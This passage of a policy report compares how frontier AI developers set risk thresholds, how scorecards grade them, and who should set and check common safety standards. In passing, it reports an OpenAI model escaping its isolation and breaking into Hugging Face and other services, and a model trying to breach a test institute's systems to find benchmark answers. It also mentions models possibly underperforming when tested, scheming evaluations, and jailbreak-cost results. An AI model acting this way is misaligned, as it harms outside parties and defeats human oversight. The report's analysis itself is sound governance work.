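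The conversion into numbers fails for known biological weapons, even though the companies' wording is most alike there. The formula is the same, with casualties in place of dollars. But unlike cybercrime, which happens every day, sophisticated biological attacks have hardly ever happened. Nobody can observe how many people try, how often they succeed or how many casualties a typical success causes, or check an estimate against events.

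Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. An attacker must complete all six, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose planning succeeds half the time, each of three practical stages succeeds 5% of the time, and the other two stages always succeed. The overall chance is then about 1 in 16,000. A chatbot that made planning perfect would double that to 1 in 8,000. Help that instead raised each practical stage to 20% would increase the overall chance to 1 in 250.

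Existing tests mostly cover planning and laboratory knowledge, where models already do very well. On the hard version of the Virology Capabilities Test, leading models scored about 52% and experts about 22%. No widely accepted test covers the later practical stages, which probably limit attackers most. The multiplication can also understate the danger, because an attacker who fails at a stage may have another way through it. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19%.

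Trials with people come closest to testing the whole process, but their results are hard to interpret. In Anthropic's trials, participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. With Opus 4.5, the ratio rose to 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and the results came without confidence intervals, so these differences could all be noise. A model might also underperform if it detects that it is being tested.

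Anterola and colleagues therefore describe a possible floor without setting one. It might apply when a model doubles the estimated chance of a successful attack, provided the increase comes from the practical stages. Experts would have to make the estimates for each stage with a shared method that nobody has yet applied across companies. A group led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on this for the EU AI Act.

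Even a working floor would be well above SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, because it is based on scenarios with far more casualties than the law requires. A company's model could therefore stay below the floor and still pose a catastrophic risk under the law.

### A floor for automated AI research

Faster AI research has no attacker and no typical incident, so expected harm is a poor scale for it. Anterola and colleagues instead looked for a speed of progress that counts as dangerous under all three companies' thresholds. Their floor applies when a model makes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

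OpenAI's Critical level describes progress in a fifth of the usual time for "several months". If that means three months, the company makes 15 months of normal progress in three, a gain of one year. A company that meets Anthropic's threshold by doubling its rate of progress for a year also gains a year. DeepMind's wording gives no figure and is compatible with either.

Anthropic's threshold and the floor imply the same gain, but they aren't interchangeable. A company that moved at twice its normal speed for ten years would meet Anthropic's threshold and never meet the floor. This is acceptable in a minimum, since Anthropic can keep its stricter threshold. However, the conversion depends on reading "several" in OpenAI's wording as three months. If it means six, the implied gain is two years.

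The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures progress by combining many benchmarks into one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which places models and benchmarks on one scale so that researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The index can continue when old benchmarks become too easy, as long as new ones replace them.

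Anthropic reports its own version of the index, with different benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 on that version, and Mythos Preview scored 161 about four and a half months later, a rate of 43.6 points a year. The baseline rate, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 16.4 points a year. Progress was therefore 2.66 times the baseline rate, well short of five times.

That result is sensitive to the baseline. Epoch AI found that the industry's best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. If the baseline were slower by the same factor, the result for Mythos Preview would be about 5.1, and the floor would apply. Anterola and colleagues suggest using either 2024 or 2018 to 2024 as the baseline, and appear to assume that the choice makes only a modest difference.

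A developer could also stay below the floor by delaying a release. If Mythos Preview had gained 31 points instead of 16, its rate would have been about 5.2 times the trend. Releasing it 30 days later would have reduced that to 4.2, even with the company running the same model internally the whole time. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest outside audits.

### When two measures disagree

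In November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times faster.

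If the floor used loss, OpenAI would have crossed it. The contrast is large, even though the measures in the table come from different developers and periods, and METR fitted a line through several models instead of comparing two.

| Measure | Models and period | Speed compared with earlier trend | At least five times? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Industry's best, from April 2024 | 1.9 | No |
| Length of tasks that models can complete (METR) | Industry's best, from October 2024 | 1.4 | No |
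| Anthropic's version of ECI | Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 2.7 | No |
| Pretraining loss | OpenAI, from February 2026 | 7.1 | Yes |

Epoch AI also examined an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. The index showed no acceleration, possibly because companies haven't trained their models for such restricted conditions.

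Loss and benchmark scores can diverge because loss leaves out everything that happens after pretraining, including reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. For years, OpenAI improved its models mainly after pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. The trend in loss over that period was therefore nearly flat, so any real improvement afterward would look like a large multiple of it.

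METR has since offered another hypothesis for why loss departs from its trend while ECI and a similar index don't. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggests in a research note of 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

A jump in loss also doesn't show that AI caused it, and the floor requires AI to be the cause. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. This explanation seems to me at least as plausible as a sudden effect of automation, and it would produce much the same graph. Whatever the cause, the acceleration might still justify stronger safeguards, because it gives defenders less time to prepare for each new model.

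The choice of measure matters in practice because OpenAI wants developers to adopt "common limits" based partly on loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's own loss curve, but he warned that loss has drawbacks as a limit. According to Lorica's summary of Anthropic's response, one drawback is that companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. An ECI floor would be harder to avoid in this way because it covers the finished model.

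The raw loss figures aren't directly comparable between companies either. OpenAI measured loss on its own private code, and Mowshowitz notes that scores also vary with the training data and with how a model divides text into tokens. Dividing a company's current rate of progress by its own earlier rate removes much of this problem, because the units cancel out. But outsiders still need the data, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

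Comparing each company with its own past also favours companies that were already fast. Suppose one company goes from 10 points a year to 50, and another goes from 30 to 90. The first crosses the floor and the second doesn't, even though the second is improving almost twice as fast. Something similar may apply to OpenAI and Anthropic. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments that the blogger still updates, nostalgebraist (2024) argues that OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's didn't speed up in this way until late 2025. A baseline from 2024 would then include part of OpenAI's acceleration but none of Anthropic's, so OpenAI might have to move faster to cross the same floor. An industry-wide baseline, which Anterola and colleagues mention as an alternative, would avoid this.

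## What published comparisons of developers measure

Several organisations publish comparisons of AI developers. They work mostly from public documents such as safety frameworks, because few outsiders can examine a company's models or question its staff. Some count what a policy contains and others grade the whole company, and the same developer can do well on one scorecard and badly on another.

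### Counting what policies contain

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers the 12 companies that had published a policy by December 2025. METR looked for nine elements and quoted the passages it found.

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Accountability mechanisms | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
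| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| How often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Drawing out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

METR's count is a good guide to which elements each company's policy includes. Nvidia's policy, for instance, has conditions for halting development, while Amazon's has them only for halting deployment. But METR counts an element as present whether the wording is strict or loose. It counts xAI among the nine companies with capability thresholds, although the numerical limits in xAI's framework mostly concern how a model behaves, such as how many restricted requests it answers, rather than what it can do.

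A company can also weaken a promise and still be counted as having one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. All four are among the eight companies that METR counted as having conditions for halting development. OpenAI loosened its policy in April 2025, well before METR's count, but the new version still had conditions of some kind. Anthropic changed its policy two months after the count.

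Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, took each measure in the safety section of the draft Code and collected matching passages from the frameworks, model cards and other documents of more than a dozen companies. For most measures, they found relevant quotes from at least five companies. This is good evidence that the Code mostly contains measures that some companies had already said they take or would take.

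The mapping is much weaker evidence about any particular company, because a relevant quote may cover only part of a measure and the five companies can differ from one measure to the next. The researchers state that the mapping doesn't indicate legal compliance. They used the third draft of the Code. Oxford's AI Governance Initiative released the report on 11 July 2025, one day after the European Commission published the final Code, so anyone who relies on the report now has to check each measure against the final text.

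### Scoring the wording

SaferAI, a nonprofit that researches AI risk management, gives partial credit instead of a yes or no. For its ratings, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and up to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and "we will" earns more than "we may consider". The criteria have different weights, but they fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance.

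Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. These figures measure how much of an ideal framework each company has written, not how safe the company is.

SaferAI's scores give a very different impression from METR's count. METR found accountability mechanisms in all 12 policies, but SaferAI gave nine of the 12 companies 0% on whether they have an executive in charge of risk. No company scored above 50% for its policy on stopping development when safeguards fall short. xAI was one of the four that got 50%, having written that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". But METR doesn't list xAI among the companies with conditions for halting development. Two careful teams read the same framework differently, as the coders did with the EU AI Act's requirements.

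One strength of SaferAI's ratings is that they are easy to dispute in detail, because Stelling and colleagues published a quote and a reason for each of their 780 scores. They discussed and revised the scores until few disagreements remained, but they don't report how often they agreed beforehand, so small gaps between companies are weak evidence of a real difference. The paper also gives OpenAI 35% for governance in one place and 39% in another, which is a bigger difference than the one between the two leading companies.

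Companies also score higher for describing their measures in detail. Amazon scored 74% for security measures because it described them over nearly three pages and named its encryption standards. xAI got 0% for saying only that its standards were appropriate. Amazon's description is more useful to a reader, but nobody checked whether it matches Amazon's systems. Stelling and colleagues also note that a company can score well for having a threshold even if it sets the threshold too high to catch anything dangerous. The ratings therefore can't show whether two companies act at the same level of danger, which is what premise 3 requires.

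G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, came third with 24%. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. A framework written with SaferAI's help would naturally contain more of what SaferAI looks for, so its involvement doesn't necessarily mean the scoring was biased.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) uses similar criteria but gives no scores. It compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft with international risk-management standards, mainly ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI. The paper finds that companies often don't define risk, explain why they chose a threshold, or say what a test result implies about the severity and likelihood of harm. The standards cover such questions more systematically, but they are abstract and rarely mention the kind of outside testing that frontier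 models need. The paper recommends that future standards tie thresholds to severity and likelihood so that people can compare the thresholds.

### Grading whole companies

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then across the six domains.

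Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 on a scale that runs to 4.3, followed by OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01) and Meta (1.32). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

For the frameworks domain, the institute used SaferAI's categories in a table that sets each company's framework beside the matching text of the EU's Code. The table is probably the most convenient guide to which risks each company covers. It shows, for example, that Meta added loss of control in a new framework in April 2026. The institute included the Code's text as background for the experts, so a good grade is not a finding that the company complies with the Code.

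Mistral has no public framework and got an F in this domain, although as a signatory of the Code it may have sent one to the AI Office. SaferAI ranks only companies with a public framework, so it puts Cohere last for a weak framework and omits Mistral, which promised in Seoul to publish one but hasn't.

The overall grades are also a poor guide to which company's model is safer. Meta ranks above the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud overall, but it got a D- in the current harms domain, where each of them got a C-. That domain includes safety benchmarks run on the companies' main models, so it is the closest of the six to what a customer might want to know. But the experts also considered privacy, watermarks and military contracts when grading it, and one of the benchmarks, AIR-Bench, is saturated. Information sharing counts as much toward the overall grade as current harms, and one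 of its indicators is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warns buyers that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform.

### Companies that describe themselves

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a comparison without scores. It invites organisations to report how they follow the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for advanced AI, then publishes the reports. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* says one aim is to let people compare how organisations manage risk. The OECD emphasises that listing an organisation is not an endorsement or a certification.

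In the first round, 19 organisations submitted reports, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. Perset and Fialho Esposito later analysed submissions from 20 organisations across a wide range of sectors and countries. Participants included frontier developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as telecoms companies and advisory firms. Meltzer, Mir Teijeiro and colleagues (2026) reviewed the first round and found that writing the reports was useful to the companies themselves and that the format was very flexible.

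The format's flexibility makes participation easier but answers harder to compare. Observatorio Global UDLAP, at a Mexican university, summarises proposals for later rounds, including more structured guidance and a clearer distinction between what organisations have done and what they plan to do. The OECD (2026) launched a second version of the format in May, mainly to attract more participants, especially small and medium-sized businesses. Its next analysis will include reports submitted by 1 September 2026. Wider participation will probably give a fuller picture of AI governance in general, but a small software company and a frontier developer have few severe risks in common.

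### Why Meta scored 21% on one scorecard and 5% on another

SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Meta 5% and DeepMind 21%. The Future of Life Institute also put DeepMind ahead of Meta, even when it graded only their frameworks.

| Scorecard | What it covers | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Frameworks | 20% | 21% |
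| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Testing, research, safeguards and plans | 21% | 5% |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2025 | Frameworks | D+ | D+ |
| Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Frameworks | C+ | D+ |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Frameworks | C | C- |

AI Lab Watch weights its seven categories from 6% to 27%, but the weights don't explain the gap. With equal weights, DeepMind would get about 20% and Meta about 4%. The date doesn't explain it either, since Stelling and colleagues quote almost the same AI Lab Watch scores from a later visit.

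The gap comes from what AI Lab Watch counts. Meta scored 1% for risk assessment and 0% in four other categories, and most of its total came from safety research. About 11 points of DeepMind's 16-point lead came from risk assessment and safety research. SaferAI scores only the framework and ignores model cards and research papers, partly because large companies publish so many more of them. Meta's framework is fairly explicit about the disasters Meta wants to prevent and how they could happen.

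However, Meta's one-point lead over DeepMind in SaferAI's scoring depends on how the groups are weighted. The lead comes from governance, where Meta scored 15% and DeepMind 11%. Their scores in the other three groups add up to the same total. If risk treatment, where DeepMind is stronger, counted for 35% of the total instead of 25% and the other groups shared the rest equally, DeepMind would be slightly ahead.

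The Future of Life Institute's grades are harder to explain, because its framework domain uses SaferAI's categories. The July edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave both DeepMind and Meta a D+. DeepMind rewrote its framework in September, and in December its grade rose to a C+ while Meta's stayed the same. But SaferAI marked DeepMind down on several criteria for the same rewrite. The old version gave twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example of a dangerous acceleration of AI research, while the new one referred only to "historical rates". The new version also allowed DeepMind to justify a release by comparing its risk with competitors'.

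The institute's latest index lists DeepMind's coverage of manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment as progress. The most likely explanation is therefore that the institute's experts cared more about the range of risks, while SaferAI cared more about precise wording. Outsiders cannot confirm this, because the institute sets no fixed weights and keeps individual grades confidential. Both companies have since updated their frameworks again, and their grades are now closer, at C and C-.

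Meta had written a relatively specific framework but, as far as AI Lab Watch could find, had published very little testing to go with it. An outsider who saw only one of these scorecards could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the company.

### What companies promise and what they do

xAI shows how far a written commitment can be from a company's conduct. SaferAI gave it 75%, a joint top score, for promising to disclose information about risks. But in July 2025 xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, despite a commitment to share test results. An earlier draft of its framework had also contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds, and when xAI published the final framework in August, it had removed them. Someone who compared only the final frameworks would miss this entirely.

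The Future of Life Institute's risk assessment domain comes closer to measuring conduct because it covers tests that companies have run, not tests they have promised. The institute found that none of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the main model it examined. OpenAI also said in the institute's survey that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use, which wasn't clear from the frameworks. The timing matters if a model can cause damage before its release, as OpenAI's unreleased model did when it broke into Hugging Face.

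These are still mostly the companies' own accounts. The institute says it can't verify them independently and has to assume official reports are truthful. Companies also rarely disclose enough for it to assess how well they protect their model weights. This is a problem for premise 5, since a scorecard built on public documents can only be as complete and reliable as those documents.

### Objections to scoring documents

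Scorecards like SaferAI's miss good work that isn't in a developer's framework. Stelling and colleagues accept that a company with strong internal practices and a short document might score below one with weak practices and a long document. They defend the scoring because frameworks are supposed to let outsiders hold companies to account, and outsiders can't do this with practices they never hear about. This is a good reason to treat the scores as a measure of public commitments, but not as a measure of safety.

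Developers also defend flexible wording. When Anthropic replaced its promise to pause, it presented the new policy as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. GovAI thinks that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't keep. A scorecard that rewards firm promises could penalise that honesty and favour a company that promises to pause but never would. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public ratings may encourage companies to make promises mainly to improve their reputation.

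The raters say flexible wording suits a company that is still learning how to manage risk, but gives regulators and the public little to check. Stelling and colleagues also praise Anthropic for explaining its change at length, which companies often don't do, and on some criteria they credit outside audits in place of firm promises. The Future of Life Institute's experts were harsher. One said Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board", and the institute wants Anthropic to reverse it. Anthropic's framework still got the best grade of the nine, a B-.

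Companies can also object that standards from aviation and nuclear power are too demanding for such a young industry. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational, but they calculate that a company could score 51%, almost three times the median, just by adopting the best commitment that any of the 12 companies has made on each criterion. Some company was willing to make each of these commitments, but that doesn't show that one company could keep them all. Companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have the best score on 24 of the 65 criteria. Strict commitments are easier to make for a developer whose models are unlikely to reach a dangerous level soon.

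## Who should set and check common categories

Every published comparison depends on what developers choose to disclose. Premise 5 is that their reports are complete and that outsiders can check them. In July 2026, an OpenAI model under test broke into Hugging Face, and the incident is evidence against both parts of this premise. Porcaro (2026) recounts in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI later disclosed breaches of several other public services, but only after more reporting by Reuters.

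### Incident reports

A company can report only the intrusions it detects. Suppose Company A's models break into outside systems 20 times in a year and the company detects 18 of the intrusions. Company B's models do so 40 times, and that company detects eight. If both report everything they know, anyone who compares the reported totals will think B is safer, even though A has half as many intrusions and much better monitoring.

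Shorter reporting deadlines don't fix this. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July 2026 version of a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act, notes that this version cut the time for reporting an incident to 72 hours, from 15 days in an earlier bill. Faster reports would help officials respond, but if the 72 hours start when the developer discovers the incident, a company that misses it because of poor monitoring has nothing to report. Officials would also need to know how much of its models' activity each company monitors and how often it misses intrusions staged as tests.

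Incident reports are more useful as a check on the categories themselves. Porcaro mentions a case that Britain's AI Security Institute published in July. During a test of hacking ability, a model tried to breach the institute's test infrastructure to find the answers to an impossible benchmark. There was no criminal and no victim, so the case fits badly in a cyber category written for human attackers. It probably wouldn't count as a reportable incident under California's SB 53 either. If people filling in a report form have to describe what the model did, what access it had and what followed before they choose a category, officials can spot a kind of event that recurs under different categories or under none.

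This works only if developers also report near misses. Qiao and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Ziosi and colleagues expect California's early decisions, including how officials should sort incoming incident information, to shape the state's approach for years.

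### What outside assessors can see and publish

Outside assessors can see some of what companies leave out. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception), Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (which studies the inner workings of models). METR had already examined several developers for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

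Governments test models too. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 told a group led by the National Security Agency to write a framework for this. Under it, developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026). According to CBS News, the White House finalised the framework in August but didn't publish it (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

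| Assessor | Access | Scope | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR staff at Anthropic | Similar to employees' | Broad; METR's published work on Anthropic includes the speed of AI research | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
| Four embedded assessors at OpenAI | Inside the company, within the agreed scope | Agreed with each assessor | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
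| METR, *Frontier Risk Report* | Each company's most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning, plus private information on how the company uses and monitors AI | The whole company rather than one model | Companies approved which private information METR could disclose |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that developers provide | Includes hacking ability | Publishes some findings, such as the attempted breach of its own systems |
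| US government review | Up to 30 days before release | Terms not public | Terms not public |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Readers must rely on even METR's judgement, because a narrow redaction can remove the most important evidence, as Anthropic's redactions largely did in METR's October assessment. Premise 5 therefore holds to some extent for a few people with inside access and fails for nearly everyone else.

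#### Whether two assessors' findings are comparable

Assessors with different scopes mostly don't produce comparable findings. OpenAI describes its outside testing as open-ended, with each team applying its own methods to a particular capability or risk. For GPT-5, the topics included long tasks without supervision, deception, planning laboratory work, and hacking. Open-ended testing is still a good way to find problems that nobody thought to look for.

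According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page, Apollo's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI published in July 2026, covered strategic deception, scheming (pursuing a hidden goal) and sabotage, and compared Sol with its earlier versions and other recent OpenAI models. The results can show whether Sol is more deceptive than its predecessors, but not whether it is more deceptive than Claude. Apollo's report and METR's work on the speed of research at Anthropic could both fall under "loss of control", but readers couldn't use them to rank OpenAI and Anthropic.

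Using one assessor for several companies helps a lot with comparison. Among the inside assessments, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* comes closest to this, since METR asked each participant for the same kinds of access and plans to repeat the assessment. The companies still decided what private information METR could publish, so a gap in the public report may reflect one company's caution rather than a real difference between companies. METR also now works inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but on different terms.

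Outside testers can answer some questions without inside access. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four public models under identical conditions. It measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get past each model's safeguards (jailbreak it) and obtain help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. This test compares developers without relying on what they report. But it covers only released models and their filters. A tester with an ordinary account can't examine an unreleased model like the one that attacked Hugging Face, or find out how well a company protects its model weights.

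Reports by different assessors would be easier to compare if they used one scale. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed one for jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to CVSS, the system security specialists use to rate software flaws. It grades a jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how broad it is and how easy it is to use. That could make two companies' jailbreak reports comparable, but someone still has to decide which grade requires a company to act. The Forum is an industry body, so if it made that decision, its members would be choosing when they have to act.

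### The case for public standards

The argument for giving that decision to a public authority starts with the fact that developers set different thresholds. A company with a weak threshold can release its models sooner, which puts pressure on stricter rivals. Developers could agree on a common minimum, but nobody could enforce it unless it were written into law. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups made many of these points in a September letter to Senate leaders. They asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed.

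#### Standards that come too early

While nobody knows which threshold is right, differences between thresholds can be useful because they let companies learn from each other. An early standard could impose the wrong threshold on everybody. For example, if a legislature had copied Anthropic's 2023 list into a statute, the law would have required a threshold for self-copying, which the company downgraded a year later, and would have left out automated research.

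This is a good argument against writing categories into a statute, but a weaker one against standards that an agency can revise. In its August blueprint, ARI (2026) proposes that the federal government develop standards in cycles, drawing on industry practice, its own technical analysis and independent experts. Each version needs a date, so that outsiders know which one a company followed. METR (2025) already does this with its template for a safety framework, dating one version 18 November 2025 and linking to the one before it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends agreeing on safeguards now and strengthening them with experience.

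Any fixed list will also miss new risks. The EU's Code of Practice addresses this with an open search for other risks, but outsiders can compare companies only on the fixed list. An authority could review that list whenever several companies identify the same new risk, or after a serious incident. METR (2025) included triggers for reassessing the whole framework in an earlier version of its template. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said it would revise its own framework, but its rivals did not have to revise theirs. Under a public standard, an incident at one company could lead to a review that applied to every company.

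#### Developers that aim for the minimum

A common minimum standard might relieve pressure on strict companies, but it could also give them an excuse to do less. A company that does more than the law requires has to explain the extra cost to its investors. Companies also try to influence where the limits are set. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential Anthropic draft that Politico obtained. The draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. These are essentially the figures in SB 53, but in the draft they would limit when the government could intervene.

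For misuse, a floor is probably worth this risk. Criminals can choose whichever model is easiest to exploit, so strong filters at two companies achieve little while a comparable model elsewhere can be broken for $300. With its leaderboard, FAR.AI published a proposed floor, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which consists entirely of defences that developers already use. It would presumably require little of the strictest companies and make the weakest models harder to exploit. The argument is less convincing for loss of control, where no attacker picks the weakest model. Each company's models add their own danger, so any relaxation by the strict companies would reduce safety.

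#### Companies that know their models best

Developers have the models, the staff and the test results, and most governments have much less of all three. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised a related problem with a blueprint for federal rules that OpenAI published in June. It said the blueprint's most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports and third-party audits, rely on methods that don't yet exist, and that there is no body of certified assessors to apply them. The institute warns that single sentences in the blueprint cover work that would take years.

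Knowing a model well doesn't give a company the authority to decide how much danger the public should accept. In *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026), Microsoft calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. The standards would build on industry practice, but governments would keep authority over the requirements. Companies also know their models less well than the objection assumes. OpenAI's model got past the controls meant to isolate it and compromised Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI now cites the episode as a reason for stronger industry-wide standards.

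The lack of methods is harder to answer, because a law can't create a valid test by requiring one. It can start by requiring incident reports and descriptions of tests, which need no new science. A cyber floor based on a fixed hacking exercise is also feasible now, but attempts to set a biological one have shown that it is not. ARI proposes a similar sequence for checking, in which government examiners would start and accredited private verifiers would assist only once there is a market for them that can resist capture by the companies they verify.

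People also disagree about which government should set the standard. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing, and he wants one federal law that overrides state laws. Comparing developers doesn't require a single law. Fifty different incident forms would be expensive and help nobody, but if every state accepted the same tests and the same form, a state could set a stricter limit without making the evidence less comparable.

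### Proposals in California and Washington

SB 53 leaves developers to write their own frameworks, so much depends on how California implements it. Ziosi and colleagues say that one of the first choices the state has to make is how detailed the frameworks should be. Vague frameworks are useless for comparison, but under SB 53, a company that writes a more detailed framework makes more commitments that it could break. If officials asked every company for the same details, such as the attacker each threshold assumes and the baseline for uplift, that disadvantage would mostly disappear.

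Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a first step, and want California to strengthen independent assessment and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The field is also small. Since finishing their work on the report, one member of the writing group has joined Anthropic, another California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves don't discredit the report, but they suggest that any authority will have trouble finding experts with no ties to the companies.

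California may soon move beyond frameworks that companies write for themselves. On 18 November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies. Independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. The recommendations would also expand incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

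These are still recommendations, but the governor has already signed two related bills. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that verify AI safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. California could therefore have approved checkers before it has a baseline for them to check against. Until then, they would probably have to rely on existing law and companies' own frameworks, and developers would still be hard to compare.

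#### The common hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal from November, would replace developers' separate thresholds with one federal scale. The document has no named author or organisation, so readers can't tell whose interests it reflects. NIST would work with the Energy Department's national laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies to define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would have six months to publish it.

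This scale is modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. Both link a level of danger to a set of precautions, as premise 3 requires, so two AI models at the same level would need the same safeguards, whoever made them. But inspectors can measure how much radioactive material a facility holds, and scientists already know a great deal about most pathogens in laboratories. Each new AI model is more like an unknown pathogen, and its level would depend on test results that companies currently produce in different ways. The proposal calls for testing the levels against real incidents, which is realistic for cyberattacks but hardly for biological ones.

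The three headings also omit harmful manipulation, one of the EU's four specified risks. There is no separate heading for automated AI research either. A developer that sells in both markets would still need a mapping between them, but it would involve one American scale instead of a different one for each company.

Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to facilities and models, to check whether the safeguards match the hazard level. Their remit would cover only national security, not content moderation or business decisions. The proposal doesn't specify what the examiners could publish. Bank examiners keep most of their findings confidential, and if AI examiners did the same, the government could compare developers but customers and researchers couldn't.

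#### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The table lists them alongside California's recommendations and the hazard scale.

| Proposal | Who sets the standards | Who tests |
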